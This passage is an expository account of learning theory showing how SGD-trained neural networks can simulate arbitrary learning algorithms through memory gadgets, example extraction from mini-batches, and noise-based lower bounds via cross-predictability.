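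Labels are 1 or −1 here, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label. Suppose the network outputs 1 and the label is −1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2·(1 − (−1)) = 4. The output unit also applies the cube, which has slope 3 at an input of 1, so the derivative with respect to the output unit's input is 12. With learning rate γ, one step of SGD subtracts

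γ · 12 · 3^(6−i) · u / wᵢ

from wᵢ. The weight changes sign and keeps its size if this amount equals 2wᵢ, which means that

6 · γ · u · 3^(6−i) = wᵢ².

There are six such equations but only one learning rate. They can all hold only if wᵢ² is proportional to 3^(6−i), so Abbe and Sandon set wᵢ = 3^(3−i/2)·s for a small positive number s. Then wᵢ² = 3^(6−i)·s², the powers of 3 cancel, and every equation becomes

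γ = s²/(6u).

The signal has to stay within the cubic piece of f, which requires s to be below 1/(18√3), or about 0.032. With s just under that limit, one flip looks like this:

| Connection | Weight before | Power of the weight in u | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (holds the bit) | 0.500 | 243 | −1.000 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 81 | −0.577 | −0.289 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 27 | −0.333 | −0.167 |
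| 4 | 0.096 | 9 | −0.192 | −0.096 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 3 | −0.111 | −0.056 |
| 6 | 0.032 | 1 | −0.064 | −0.032 |

Weights early in the chain influence u far more than later ones, because their effect passes through more cubing units. They therefore receive larger updates, and the designer makes these weights larger to match.

Only the first weight carries information, but all six change sign together. Every power in u is odd, so the six sign changes cancel and u keeps its value. The gadget is then ready for another flip at the same learning rate. A program can therefore rewrite a bit any number of times, whereas the memory weights of Abbe and colleagues change only once. The number of gadgets that hold data depends on how much memory the algorithm uses, not on how long it runs.

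However, the flips must be exact. If the weights are slightly off, each flip tends to increase the error, so the noise-tolerant version of the construction does not use rewriting.

### Making the output exactly 1 or −1

The derivation assumed that the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at every step. With any other output, the error would have a different size and the weights would not reach their target values. Keeping the output at exactly 1 or −1 takes some care, because each open gadget adds u to the output unit's input, and the number of bits a program must change varies from step to step.

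Abbe and Sandon choose s so that 1/u is a whole number, m′, and they ensure that exactly m′ gadgets are open at every step. Each contributes u, so the total is 1, and the cube of 1 is 1. Besides the gadgets that hold the algorithm's memory, the network has m′ padding gadgets whose bits mean nothing. To change five bits of memory, the circuit opens those five gadgets and m′ − 5 padding gadgets. Because m′ is at least as large as the number of memory bits, padding can always bring the number of open gadgets to exactly m′.

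To output −1, each gadget needs a second chain. This chain shares the first two connections, then runs through three units and a control unit of its own. Its last weight is −s, so it contributes −u. The circuit opens positive chains to output 1 and negative chains to output −1. When the output is −1 and the label is 1, the error and the contribution have both changed sign, so their product is the same as before and the same learning rate flips the stored bit.

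The output connections all belong to memory gadgets, so the network's output comes from the gadgets that are open for writing. If the output is wrong, every open gadget flips. If it is right, the error and all the derivatives are zero, so no open gadget flips.

### Learning from a deliberate mistake

The network can therefore store something only when its output is wrong. Changing the loss function doesn't help, because any smooth loss with its minimum at the correct answer has a slope of zero there.

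Recording only examples whose labels differ from the network's output would distort what the algorithm learns. For example, a very simple learner might record examples and then always predict the more common label among them. If the network outputs −1 throughout training, this learner can record only examples with label 1, so it will then always predict 1, even if 90% of the labels are −1. More sophisticated learners could fail in less obvious ways, since a learning algorithm has no guarantees on examples from the wrong distribution.

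Abbe and Sandon considered having the network output 1/2 or −1/2 instead, so that there is always an error. But an output of 1/2 is too high by 3/2 if the label is −1 and too low by 1/2 if the label is 1. A learning rate that changes a weight from 0.5 to −0.5 when the label is −1 would change it to about 0.83 when the label is 1, which the gadget can't use.

The solution uses one of the random input bits as a guess at the label. The circuit works out what the memory should contain if the guess is right, opens the gadgets that need to change, and makes the network output the opposite of the guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong and SGD carries out the prepared write. Otherwise, the output is correct and the memory doesn't change.

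This also solves the problem that the network never receives the label. The circuit prepares a write that already contains a label, and SGD carries out the write only if that label is correct.

The guess is a coin flip independent of the example, so each example is equally likely to be stored, and the stored examples follow the original distribution. About half of the examples are discarded, so training needs roughly twice as many as the algorithm itself. There is a small chance that too few guesses will be right. If an algorithm needs 1,000 examples and training runs for 2,200 steps, this happens in about one run in 100,000. The o(1) in the theorem covers such failures.

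The other random bit is for algorithms that make random choices of their own. One per example is enough, because an algorithm that needs more can use extra steps to copy random bits into memory. Each extra step takes about two more examples.

Part of the memory counts the examples stored so far. Once there are enough, the circuit outputs the algorithm's prediction for each new input instead of a guess, and leaves the algorithm's memory unchanged. If a prediction is wrong, SGD flips all the open gadgets as usual, but these are now all padding, so further training does not damage what the network has learned.

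### How much of the work training does

In this design, the circuit computes the results in a single forward pass, and gradient descent only stores them. One might object that training then computes nothing, and that a large enough circuit could do all the computation between one example and the next.

But the designer can choose how to divide the work. Abbe and Sandon note that an algorithm that spends a long time on each example can instead pause at regular intervals, draw a new example and ignore it. This spreads a long computation over many training steps, so the circuit can be small. At the extreme, the circuit carries out one step of a Turing machine, and SGD stores the new tape. Half of these writes fail. A failed write leaves the old tape in place and the circuit prepares the same step again, so each machine step takes two examples on average.

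Suppose a program uses 1,000 cells of tape and runs for a million steps. A circuit without memory needs a copy of the tape for every step, or a billion cells. The network needs gates for one step on 1,000 cells, memory for one tape, the padding, and about two million examples. It could not get past the first step without the weight updates, so training is a necessary part of the computation even though the forward pass performs every logical operation.

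### A parity learner for three bits

The parity learner that Abbe and Sandon describe stores examples until every possible input is a sum of stored inputs, with addition modulo 2 in each position. For n-bit inputs, it needs n(n + 1) bits of memory for the examples and about log₂(n + 1) bits for a counter.

For each new input, the circuit checks whether the input is a sum of stored inputs. If it is, its label must be the sum of their labels, so the network outputs that sum. If it isn't, the example contains new information, and the circuit prepares to store it with a guessed label.

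With n = 3, the memory has 14 bits: three records of four bits each (the input followed by its label) and a two-bit counter. The run below uses positions 1 and 3 as the hidden subset, as in the earlier example of Gaussian elimination. In the table, labels and outputs appear as 0 and 1, which the network represents as −1 and 1.

| Step | Input | Label | Guess | Output | Records after the step | Counter |
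|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0000 0000 0000 | 00 |
| 2 | 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0111 0000 0000 | 01 |
| 3 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0111 1101 0000 | 10 |
| 4 | 101 | 0 | not needed | 0 | 0111 1101 0000 | 10 |
| 5 | 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0111 1101 0000 | 10 |
| 6 | 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0111 1101 1110 | 11 |
| 7 | 001 | 1 | not needed | 1 | 0111 1101 1110 | 11 |

At step 1 the guess is 0, so the circuit prepares the record 1100 and a counter of 01. Storing these would change three bits, so the circuit opens the gadgets for those bits along with m′ − 3 padding gadgets. The output, 1, happens to be correct, so the error is zero and the memory stays empty.

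At step 2 the guess is right, so the output is wrong. SGD flips three bits in the first record and one in the counter. Step 3 repeats the input from step 1, this time with a correct guess. SGD again flips three bits in the new record, and it flips two in the counter to go from 01 to 10.

The input at step 4 is the sum of the two stored inputs, since 011 + 110 = 101. Their labels are both 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so the network outputs 0 without having seen this input before. At step 5 the input 111 is not a sum of the stored ones, but the guess fails. The guess succeeds at step 6, and the memory is then complete. The network can now label all eight inputs. At step 7, for instance, 001 = 110 + 111, and the labels add to 1 + 0 = 1.

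A run of this kind takes just under nine examples on average if the inputs are uniformly random. For 100 bits the average is about 203, because nearly every input is new until the memory is almost full.

A NeurIPS referee assumed that SGD is a statistical-query method and asked why this result did not contradict the known lower bound for learning parities. There is no contradiction because the bound applies only to methods that use approximate averages, while each successful write in this network stores one example exactly.

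Parities can be learned without the random guess because, as Abbe and Sandon point out, examples with a single label are enough. If the network outputs 0 throughout training, it stores only examples with label 1. As long as the hidden subset isn't empty, the inputs with label 1 span the whole space, so the biased selection doesn't prevent learning. Few learning problems can be solved from such a biased sample, and the general theorem needs the random guess.

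The memory for this learner grows with the square of n, which is close to the minimum, even though n bits are enough to write down the hidden subset. Abbe and Sandon cite a theorem by Ran Raz on the memory that parity learning requires. It implies that a network with substantially fewer than n²/log n connections, each storing a number of modest precision, cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples. Such a network can still represent any parity with only two layers. The limit comes from the learning process, which has to hold many examples at once before it can combine them. Abbe and Sandon's own network for parities has a size on the order of n² and a number of layers proportional to log n.

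### What the construction costs

The constant factor in "on the order of n²" is enormous, because each of the five units in a chain cubes a number smaller than 1 and the signal shrinks rapidly. With the weights in the sign-flip table, the first unit outputs almost 1, the second 0.024, the third 6 × 10⁻⁸, the fourth 2 × 10⁻²⁵ and the fifth 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. The last connection reduces this to u = 7.5 × 10⁻⁸⁰.

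The open gadgets have to add up to 1, so the network needs more than 10⁷⁹ of them, even to learn parities on three bits. That is about a tenth of the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem still holds because the figure of 10⁷⁹ does not grow with n, and a polynomial bound allows any constant factor.

Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that this makes the network impractically large, and they attribute the size to the repeated cubing. If the middle piece of the activation function raised its input to the power 11/9 instead of 3, the minimum would be on the order of 1,000 gadgets. The slope at zero would still be zero, as the control units require, but the signal would shrink far more slowly. The figure of 10⁷⁹ therefore results from a convenient choice of function, not from the difficulty of computing by training.

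The learning rate is just as extreme. The formula γ = s²/(6u) gives about 2 × 10⁷⁵ for the smallest version, while rates used in practice are usually well below 1. The rate grows almost in proportion to the memory once the algorithm needs more than 10⁷⁹ bits. It has to be huge because the gradients are too small to move the weights otherwise. Abbe and colleagues later avoided both problems with their five-piece activation function and a learning rate of 1 or 2.

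The construction has other unusual features, even with a smaller exponent. Abbe and Sandon list an activation function nobody uses, units without the usual connection from a constant unit, and a learning rate chosen so that every successful write overshoots the minimum of the loss. They add that simulating an algorithm this way is much less efficient than running it. A referee also doubted that we can learn anything about the networks people train from such a complicated one.

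They also outline, without proof, how a more ordinary network might do the same job. At a lower learning rate, a memory weight can't reach its new value in one step, so the designer would start it at a local maximum of the loss. A slight push in one direction would then grow over the following steps until the weight settled. During most steps the network would not try to learn anything, which would give earlier writes time to finish. Very low starting weights, followed by connections with high weights, would determine which parts of the network change quickly and which hardly change.

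The sign flip also requires a batch size of one. Suppose SGD averages over two examples, a gadget is open for both, and the output is wrong on only one of them. The average gradient is then half as large as planned, so the first two weights in the chain change by −w instead of −2w, and both become exactly zero. This erases the stored bit, and the gadget cannot recover because the derivative with respect to each of these two weights is now zero on every example.

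## Larger batches: recovering single examples from averaged gradients

With a batch of two, averaging can halve a planned sign flip and erase the stored bit. Abbe and colleagues avoid this with a basic write operation that stores in each memory weight the batch average of a quantity the designer chose. But a learner such as the one for parities needs whole examples, each with its own label, so the network must recover those examples from the averages.

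### Turning averages into counts

Suppose the chosen quantity is always 0 or 1. For example, it might be 1 only when the label and the first input bit are both 1. Its average over b examples is the number of 1s divided by b. Rounding and the step counter together shift the stored value by at most 3ρ, where ρ is the gradient precision. If ρ is below 1/(8b), this shift is less than 3/(8b), which is under half the distance between neighbouring multiples of 1/b. The protected circuit can then recover the count exactly by rounding to the nearest multiple. With b = 4 and ρ = 1/64, a stored value of 0.72 rounds to 3/4, so the quantity was 1 for three of the four examples.

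Counts of single bits are not enough, because a batch with the inputs 00 and 11 gives the same counts as one with 01 and 10. The network could count every possible example separately, but this would take exponentially many weights, because n input bits and a label have 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible values. Abbe and colleagues found a procedure that needs at most n + 1 counts per batch.

### The extraction procedure

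The procedure treats each example as a string, the label followed by the input bits. It builds a prefix one bit at a time, starting from the empty string and using a fresh batch in each round. In each round it counts how many examples in the batch begin with the current prefix and, for each later position, how many of those have a 1 there.

If no example matches, the procedure keeps the prefix and tries the next batch. If exactly one matches, every other count is 0 or 1. These counts give the remaining bits of that example, and the procedure returns it. If w > 1 examples match and w₁ of them have 1 as their next bit, the procedure extends the prefix with a 1 with probability w₁/w, and with a 0 otherwise. If the prefix reaches full length, it is the extracted example.

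In a run with b = 4 and two input bits, where the label is the parity of both bits, the only possible strings are 000, 101, 110 and 011.

| Round | Prefix | Fresh batch | Matches | Matches with next bit 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 101, 011, 110, 000 | 4 | 2 | adds 1 (probability 1/2) |
| 2 | 1 | 000, 011, 011, 000 | 0 | 0 | tries again |
| 3 | 1 | 110, 101, 101, 000 | 3 | 1 | adds 0 (probability 2/3) |
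| 4 | 10 | 011, 101, 110, 000 | 1 | 1 | returns 101 |

The result is the input 01 with label 1. In round 3, the gradient step stores about 0.75 for the matches and about 0.25 for the matches whose next bit is 1. The circuit converts these values to 3 and 1 before it chooses the next bit.

The label comes first in the string because the basic write can record facts about only one label at a time. Once the first round has fixed the label, every later count covers only examples with that label. The steps reserved for the other label are then wasted, which doubles the number of steps. The random choices use bits that the designer places in the starting weights, about log₂ b per round.

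### Why the extracted examples are representative

Choosing the next bit at random, in proportion to the counts, makes the extracted examples follow the original distribution, as guessing the labels does in single-example SGD. Suppose 90% of labels are 1. The expected fraction of examples with label 1 in a batch of four is then 0.9, so the chosen prefix begins with 1 exactly 90% of the time. A rule that always followed the majority and broke ties with a coin toss would choose label 1 about 97% of the time. The same argument applies to each later bit, among the examples that match the prefix so far.

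Abbe and colleagues prove that one extraction takes at most 10(n + 1) rounds on average, whatever the distribution. While batches average more than 1/5 of a match, at least one batch in eight has a match, so each new bit takes only a few rounds. Once matches are rarer than that, at least four out of five batches with a match have only one, so the procedure usually finishes at the next match. A very rare prefix could take a long time to match again, but the rarer a prefix is, the less likely the procedure is to choose it.

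The number of rounds depends on the data. With uniformly random inputs, each extra bit roughly halves the number of matches, so about log₂ b bits are enough to isolate an example. If all the examples are identical, the procedure has to specify all n + 1 bits.

This is wasteful in either case. The run above used 16 examples to recover one. To obtain m examples with a failure probability of at most δ, the proof allows 20m(n + 1)/δ training steps, including the idle ones. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits and δ = 0.01, that is 202 million steps, each with a fresh batch. The number is polynomial, as the theorem requires, but single-example SGD with a guessed label needs only about 2,000 steps to do the same.

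### Several counts from the same batch

The procedure relies on getting many counts from each batch. In the last round of the example, the circuit must determine both that one string matches and what that same string's remaining bit is. Ke Yang had earlier studied learners that receive the exact average answer to a single yes-or-no question about each fresh batch, and proved that they cannot do everything a sample-based learner can. Gradient descent isn't restricted to one average per batch, because every batch produces a derivative for each weight.

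Under the restriction, SGD can need a very large number of examples. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) analyse a form of SGD that updates one weight per step and rounds each example's derivative to d bits before averaging. To learn a parity of k out of n bits, it needs at least on the order of √N/2ᵈ examples, where N is the number of ways to choose the k bits. For 50 out of 100 bits and d = 8, this is around 10¹². Reducing the batch size, even to one, doesn't help because the method obtains only d bits of information about each example.

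Singhal and colleagues also write that lower bounds for statistical queries transfer directly to SGD in general. That claim is too broad. Their proof covers only updates to one weight at a time, and ordinary SGD with small batches and fine precision can extract whole examples.

### The theorem on batch size and precision

The main theorem of Abbe and colleagues has four parts. In each, T is the number of training steps, p is the number of weights and δ is the permitted loss of accuracy.

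If bρ is below 1/8, mini-batch SGD on a neural network can simulate any sample-based learner. If ρ is also below 1/12, a network of polynomial size is enough to simulate a polynomial-time learner. Neither b nor ρ has to depend on the learner. For example, with b = 4 and ρ = 1/64, a large enough network can simulate a learner whether it needs a thousand examples or a billion.

Conversely, a sample-based learner can always simulate mini-batch SGD. It needs T·b examples, and it computes the gradients itself.

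If bρ² exceeds a constant times log(Tp/δ), mini-batch SGD can do no more than a method that uses T·p statistical queries with tolerance ρ/8. It therefore can't learn parities in polynomial time.

Mini-batch SGD can simulate any statistical-query method at any batch size, if ρ is one sixteenth of the method's tolerance. When one batch is too small to answer a query accurately, the network repeats the query on several batches and averages the answers.

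The third part holds because a large batch has nearly the same average as the whole distribution. Suppose ρ = 1/4 and the true average of some derivative is 0.30. A large batch might give 0.31, and 0.25 is a permitted rounded value for both. Someone who knows only the true average can therefore supply every gradient, so the training run receives no information specific to the batch. A small batch might give 0.60. The permitted values are then 0.5 and 0.75, so the gradient contains information that the true average does not.

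The rounding model permits a total error of at most 3ρ/4, and the proof uses all of it: ρ/2 for rounding to a multiple of ρ, ρ/8 for the tolerance of the query, and ρ/8 for the difference between the batch and the distribution. By a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, that last difference exceeds ρ/8 with probability at most 2·exp(−bρ²/128) for any one derivative. Training uses T·p derivatives, and all of them must stay within the limit. The probability that any of them fails is small enough if bρ² is at least 128·ln(4Tp/δ), so the unspecified constant in the theorem need not be much larger than 128.

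To see how far apart the two conditions are, take a billion weights, a million steps and δ = 0.01:

| Precision ρ | Largest batch for extraction | Batch beyond which only statistical queries remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴ | 1 | 1.3 million |
| 2⁻⁸ | 31 | 340 million |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 8,191 | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 2,097,151 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

At ρ = 2⁻⁸, the first condition requires b to be below 32. The second requires b to exceed 65,536 times the product of the constant and the logarithm, and that product is about 5,200 here. The numbers of weights and steps have little effect because they appear only inside the logarithm.

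### The range between the thresholds

Abbe and colleagues don't know what mini-batch SGD can do between the two thresholds, and no later paper appears to have settled the question. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, still use the upper condition in its original form. They show that if training under this condition can learn every function in some class, whatever the distribution of the inputs, then a weighted sum of polynomially many randomly chosen, fixed functions can approximate most functions in the class. Training a network in this regime therefore has little advantage over fitting such a sum, at least when the learner must work for every input distribution.

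Work on privacy suggests that, between the thresholds, rounded averages can retain a lot of information about individual examples at batch sizes far above 31. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) restates a theorem by Dinur and Nissim about a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people. Someone who can ask how many people have the bit 1 in each of enough chosen groups can reconstruct almost the whole database if the errors in the answers are small compared with √n. For a batch of b = 10,000 examples and ρ = 2⁻⁸, an error of ρ in an average shifts the count by about 39, while √b is 100.

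However, the theorem assumes that the questioner can pick out people by name and query the same database repeatedly. A network can select examples only by their content, and each gradient comes from a new batch. The result suggests that the lower threshold is not a natural limit, but it doesn't provide a way to extract single examples from larger batches.

The upper threshold may also not describe real training, because the rounding model of Abbe and colleagues lets borderline values round either way. This strengthens the positive result, because extraction works even with the least favourable rounding. But it weakens the negative result, which can be proved by choosing the roundings that hide the difference between the batch and the distribution. A computer that always rounds to the nearest multiple might preserve part of that difference.

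Barzilai and Shamir (2026) make this objection to the whole approach in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. They call the formal link between SGD and statistical queries tenuous because the noise in actual SGD comes from the choice of examples and no adversary controls it. They list several learning problems on which SGD does better than the statistical-query model predicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise restricts these lower bounds mainly to gradients averaged over the whole distribution, with noise added.

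### Reusing one training set

Extraction is simpler in full-batch gradient descent because the network can make successive queries about the same m examples. If ρ is below 1/(8m), the network can recover the whole training set without random choices.

If the first batch in the table, 101, 011, 110 and 000, is the complete training set, the first count shows that two strings begin with 1, so the other two begin with 0. The next two counts show that each pair contains one string with first input bit 1 and one with 0. Four more counts give the last bits, so seven counts recover all four examples. In general, m(n + 1) counts are enough, and 2m(n + 1) training steps allow for the two labels.

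The network can then run any sample-based learner on the recovered examples with no loss of accuracy. So training can be universal even if it never draws a new example after the start. The weakness that Abbe and Sandon found in training with very large batches therefore comes from averaging combined with coarse rounding.

The precision has to grow with the training set because one example changes the average by only 1/m, and rounding can hide that change if ρ is much larger than 1/m. The required number of bits grows slowly, from 13 for a thousand examples to 23 for a million and 43 for a trillion. Mini-batch SGD with b = 4 needs only 6 bits however many examples the learner uses. At a fixed precision of 2⁻⁸, the full-batch construction can handle learners that use up to 31 examples in total, while mini-batch SGD can collect any number of examples from batches of up to 31.

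Abbe and colleagues also prove an upper limit for full-batch training, but it is much weaker. Training p weights for T steps on m examples reduces to statistical queries if mρ² exceeds a constant times T·p·log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ). The number of examples therefore has to exceed the number of weights times the number of steps, whereas the mini-batch requirement depends only on the logarithm of that product.

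The difference arises because each gradient depends on the weights, and the weights already depend on the same examples. The proof therefore has to cover every query that could arise in training after every possible sequence of answers, and there are exponentially many such queries. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes the general pattern. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries if all the queries are fixed in advance, but with roughly the square root of the number of queries if each may depend on earlier answers, even with the best known methods of answering.

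If the precision ρ stays at 2⁻⁸ while the training set grows, extraction by exact counting fails above 31 examples, but the upper limit doesn't rule out another method that uses more weights or more steps. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether full-batch gradient descent could still simulate every sample-based learner with polynomially many weights and steps. They also expect similar theorems to hold for random mini-batches from a fixed training set, which is closer to common practice, but they don't prove them.

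### Number formats and batch sizes in current training

To see which condition a modern training run meets, we need its precision and its batch size b, which depends on what counts as an example. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training a language model with 8 billion weights on 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update, or 4,194,304 tokens. The theorem assumes independent examples, and tokens from the same text are not independent, so 512 is the better figure for b.

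Even 512 is far above 31. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) compares batches of 1,024, 512 and 256 and finds that smaller batches give better results for the same amount of data. The developers still chose 512 because a batch of 256 did not use their hardware efficiently. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) includes experiments with much larger batches, of 25 and 50 million tokens.

The precision is harder to determine. Just below 1, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻⁸ apart in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and 2⁻²⁴ apart in the standard 32-bit format. If we use these spacings as ρ, a batch of 512 is in the undetermined range for bfloat16 but well within the range for extraction at 32 bits. Developers often mix the two formats. For example, Applied Compute, which trained the language model Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning, computed with bfloat16 weights but collected the gradients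 in 32 bits.

Newer methods use formats with only 4 bits. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) lists the available magnitudes as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If we rescale them so that the largest is 1, neighbouring values are between 1/12 and 1/3 apart. With ρ = 1/12, extraction would fail for any batch larger than one.

But that comparison is misleading, because these methods round the numbers that enter the matrix multiplications, before the averaging, while ρ describes rounding after it. *TetraJet-v2* and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) both use stochastic rounding in the backward pass. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so the result is correct on average. Over a large batch, most of these errors cancel. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to a trillion tokens with a method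 that is also correct on average and has a smaller error. The counts in the extraction procedure rely on the values 0 and 1, which 4-bit formats represent exactly. Coarse formats inside the multiplications therefore don't rule out extraction, and the precision of the sum matters more.

The rounding of gradients when processors exchange them is a closer counterpart to ρ. *GeoFP8* (2026) compares 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of this exchange for batches of 512 on 32 processors. If each processor handles an equal share, it averages 16 examples before rounding. A bfloat16 number can store a count out of 16 exactly, so the first rounding would lose nothing, and the outcome would depend on how precisely the system adds the 32 results.

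Floating-point formats also differ from the theorem's model in their spacing, which could make extraction easier. The model rounds to multiples of ρ, but floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. The average 3/4,194,304 would round to zero at ρ = 2⁻⁸, yet bfloat16 represents it exactly. The extraction procedure needs exact counts mainly when few examples match. When many match, a small error in the count only slightly biases the choice of the next bit. A version for floating-point numbers might therefore work with much larger batches than 1/(8ρ), though this would need its own proof. In the 4-bit formats, however, groups of 16 or 32 numbers share a scale factor, so one large value makes the spacing coarser for the rest of its group.

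The theorem also assumes clipped derivatives and plain SGD. The runs in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* and *GeoFP8* use the optimisers AdamW and Muon, whose momentum would disturb the writes. For a run with 512 sequences and a 32-bit gradient sum, the main obstacles to simulating an arbitrary learner are therefore the optimiser and the lack of starting weights designed for the purpose, rather than numerical precision.

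## How noise in the gradients ends the simulation

Besides rounding errors, updates can contain random noise, which some training methods add deliberately. The constructions above depend on precise updates. Abbe and Sandon redesigned their network to run any efficient learning algorithm even if every update to every weight is off by up to 1/(n²·t), where n is the input length and t is the number of examples. This holds even for the worst possible errors within that range. Training on gradients averaged over all inputs is far more fragile, because exponentially small noise stops it from learning parities.

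### A memory that tolerates noise

With noise, each flip of the original sign-flipping gadget magnifies its errors. The gadget also no longer closes properly, because the control unit's cancellation leaves a small remainder. This makes the weights drift, and they drift faster the further they get from their targets. The output is also never exactly 1 or −1, so even a correct output changes the open gadgets slightly.

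The redesign gives the activation function a dead zone, where inputs of size up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ produce an output of exactly zero. Outside the dead zone, the function is again a cube that levels off at 2 and −2. When a cancellation is slightly imperfect, the result now lands in the dead zone, so no gradient passes.

Each gadget is also write-once, and the network outputs 1/2 throughout the learning phase, so there is always an error. With the squared difference as the loss, the derivative with respect to the output is 2·(1/2 − 1) = −1 if the label is 1, and 2·(1/2 + 1) = 3 if the label is −1. Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that a derivative of −1 doubles every weight in the gadget's chain. A derivative of 3 then subtracts three times each weight, which leaves −2 times the original. Two units read the result, one from the sign of the first weight and the other from the size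 of the signal:

| State of the gadget | First weight | Output of the sign unit | Output of the size unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet written | 0.25 | 2 | 0.00000001 |
| Written, label 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.00005 |
| Written, label −1 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.00005 |

A write-once gadget can use such unequal changes, so the network no longer has to guess labels or discard half of its examples.

After a write, the signal that the control unit must cancel is 2⁴⁰ times stronger. A second control unit with a larger weight takes over and keeps the gadget closed.

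The memory has one gadget for every combination of time step, input position and bit value. Suppose the input at step 3 is 01 and its label is −1. The circuit opens the gadget for "step 3, position 1, value 0" and the one for "step 3, position 2, value 1". The first weight in each gadget moves to −0.5, and its sign records the label. The input is recorded by which gadgets were opened. Storing 1,000 examples of 100 bits each takes 200,000 gadgets.

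The original network needed more than 10⁷⁹ open gadgets to produce its output. Here a separate unit supplies almost all of the output, so that many gadgets are no longer needed. Other constants are still extreme: the learning rate is about 2 × 10⁸³, and the proof allows the noise on any weight to total at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ over all of training. The stated tolerance of 1/(n²·t) per step therefore holds only for inputs longer than about 10²³ bits, and shorter inputs require smaller noise.

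In this version, training only stores the examples. A single large circuit then runs the whole learning algorithm on them. It seems the gadgets could also store intermediate results, since the circuit controls which gadgets open, but each new result would need new gadgets.

### Cross-predictability

To show when noise defeats training, Abbe and Sandon measure how much the possible target functions have in common. With labels of 1 and −1, the correlation of two functions is the average of their product over random inputs. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The cross-predictability of a class is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn independently from it:

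CP = E over F, F′ of ( E over X of F(X)·F′(X) )².

The product of two parities is the parity over the positions in exactly one of their two subsets. Unless the subsets are identical, that product is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so their correlation is 0. The cross-predictability of parities is therefore the probability of drawing the same subset twice, which is 1/8 for three bits and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100 bits.

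If the hidden subset has exactly k positions, the cross-predictability is 1 divided by the number of such subsets. With 100 bits, this is 1/4,950 for k = 2 and about 10⁻²⁹ for k = 50. Abbe and Sandon prove that noisy training on full gradients with polynomial resources can learn such parities only if k stays constant as the number of bits grows. For constant k, the designer can build every candidate parity into the first layer.

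Cross-predictability is an average, so it describes a typical target. Much of the theory of statistical queries instead uses the size of the largest set of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class. For example, suppose a class contains the 2ⁿ parities and the roughly 2^(n²) functions that agree with the first input bit on all but n inputs. The largest nearly uncorrelated set still has at least 2ⁿ members, but a function drawn at random is almost certainly one of those that nearly match the first bit, which are easy to learn, and the cross-predictability is close to 1.

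High cross-predictability doesn't guarantee that the target can be learned. For example, the target might be the constant function 1 with probability 1/ln n, the constant function −1 with the same probability, and a completely random function otherwise. For n = 1,000, the cross-predictability is about 0.08, but the target is random 71% of the time, and no efficient method can learn it in those cases.

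Abbe and Sandon expect realistic image tasks to have high cross-predictability, because their labels correlate with simple features. For example, the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue.

### Why training on averages resembles training on coin flips

The proof compares two copies of a network that start with the same weights. One trains on the true labels, and the other on labels decided by coin flips. The second copy can't learn anything about the target, so it labels half of new inputs correctly. If both copies end up with nearly the same distribution of weights, the first can't do much better.

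Abbe and Sandon measure the difference between the two distributions by their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. One such event is that the network labels a new input correctly, so the accuracy of the first copy is at most 1/2 plus this distance.

The total variation distance builds up step by step. Suppose both copies start a step with the weights of the coin-flip copy. The true labels and the coin flips give slightly different average gradients, so without noise the new weights would differ by a small distance Δ. After Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to both, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most Δ/(2σ).

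We can bound Δ by looking at the derivative with respect to one weight. The weights of the coin-flip copy contain no information about the target, so this derivative is a function of the input and label that doesn't depend on the hidden subset. The gap between its two averages is proportional to its correlation with the target parity. No function can correlate strongly with many parities, because its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ of them add up to its average square. For example, with three bits, a function that equals one of the eight parities has a squared correlation of 1 with that parity and 0 with the other seven. Averaged over all parities, the squared gap is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ times the average squared derivative.

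Applying the same random update rule to both copies can't increase the total variation distance between them, so that distance is at most the sum of the differences introduced at each step.

### The bound and its numbers

For a general class of functions and batches of m fresh examples, Abbe and Sandon's Theorem 3 states that

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1/σ) · JF · (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

JF, the "junk flow", is the learning rate times the length of the gradient when the labels are chosen by coin flips, summed over all steps. It depends on the network and its starting weights but not on the target.

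The theorem defines this length as the length of the average gradient, but the proof needs the root-mean-square length of the gradients on individual examples, which can be larger. One line of the proof treats the two as equal. A cruder bound from the same paper avoids this problem by replacing JF with γ·T·A·√|E|, where γ is the constant learning rate, T is the number of steps, |E| is the number of weights, and every derivative lies between −A and A.

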